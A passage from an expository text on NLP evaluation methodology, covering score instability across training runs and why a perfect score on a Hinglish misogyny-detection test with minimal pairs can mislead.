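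The design of the test can amplify the differences. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several kinds of model ten times each. After adjustment for the size of the test, the standard deviation on one test was 27 times that on MultiNLI. They trace this to items that resemble each other. If cᵢ is 1 when a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise, the variance of accuracy between runs is

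Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) [Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

How much a test score varies between runs depends on the variance of each item and the covariance between items. The covariance is large when the same runs get the same items right. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and each run has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of the score between runs is 1.6 percentage points. If the items all come from one template and each run gets either all or none of them right, it is 50 points.

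Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two sums separately and writing more varied items. RoBERTa's scores over ten runs had a standard deviation of only 0.59 points on *ConjNLI* (2020), a more varied test of sentences with words such as "and" and "or".

Differences in scores between training runs don't invalidate a test of one finished model. If a company wants to know whether the model it is about to release uses a shortcut, the scores of other training runs are irrelevant. Those scores matter when someone draws a conclusion about a type of model or a training method.

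### Perfect scores

A high score can be as misleading as a low one. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a test for detectors of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Latin letters. They first examined an existing set of 500 comments in which placeholders had replaced the slurs. A rule that labelled every comment with a placeholder misogynistic was right every time, so the redaction had created a perfect cue.

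Yadav and Bhardwaj's replacement has 416 items, including 163 minimal pairs. In one pair, both sentences report that someone called a woman the same slur, but the second adds that doing so is wrong. They label only the first misogynistic. Half of the items with slurs are misogynistic, so the presence of a slur does not predict the label. They balance words about women in the same way.

Five simple classifiers got both items right in 53 to 71% of all pairs. A large language model scored 100%, but it had written the items itself and had information about how the test worked. Yadav and Bhardwaj acknowledge that its score is therefore an optimistic upper bound. They provide a program for testing other language models but have not run it.

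They also treat the perfect score as independent confirmation of their labels, but this confirmation is weak because the model that wrote the items probably shares the assumptions behind the labels. The model marked three sentence patterns as borderline, two of which report a slur without condemning it. The first sentence in the example above does the same, and another reader might not call it misogynistic. People who took no part in the design would have to label the items to settle this.

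The number of items also makes the result look stronger than it is. The 416 items come from only 40 patterns, and the model labelled each pattern once. Even for a model with no knowledge of the design, 40 correct answers out of 40 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 7% on new patterns. If the 416 items were independent, that limit would be 0.7%.

A test can't distinguish a model that scores 100% from a better one, and it may miss a weak shortcut, such as the small gender bias in the biographies of professors and nurses. Comparing log-odds within each pair could reveal the shortcut, and harder items would allow models to differ in accuracy.

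A model with a perfect score may still rely on cues that the pairs were not designed to separate. In the Hinglish test, a slur no longer reveals the right answer, but words of condemnation such as *galat* ("wrong") still can. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences got both items right in 82% of the pairs with slurs, even though the slurs were masked and the test patterns were absent from its training data. A model that has learned to look for condemnation could pass these pairs and still fail to flag a comment that condemns a woman in abusive terms. Detecting this shortcut would require new pairs that keep the word of condemnation but change its target. An automatic search for cues might suggest such pairs when testers have not thought of them.
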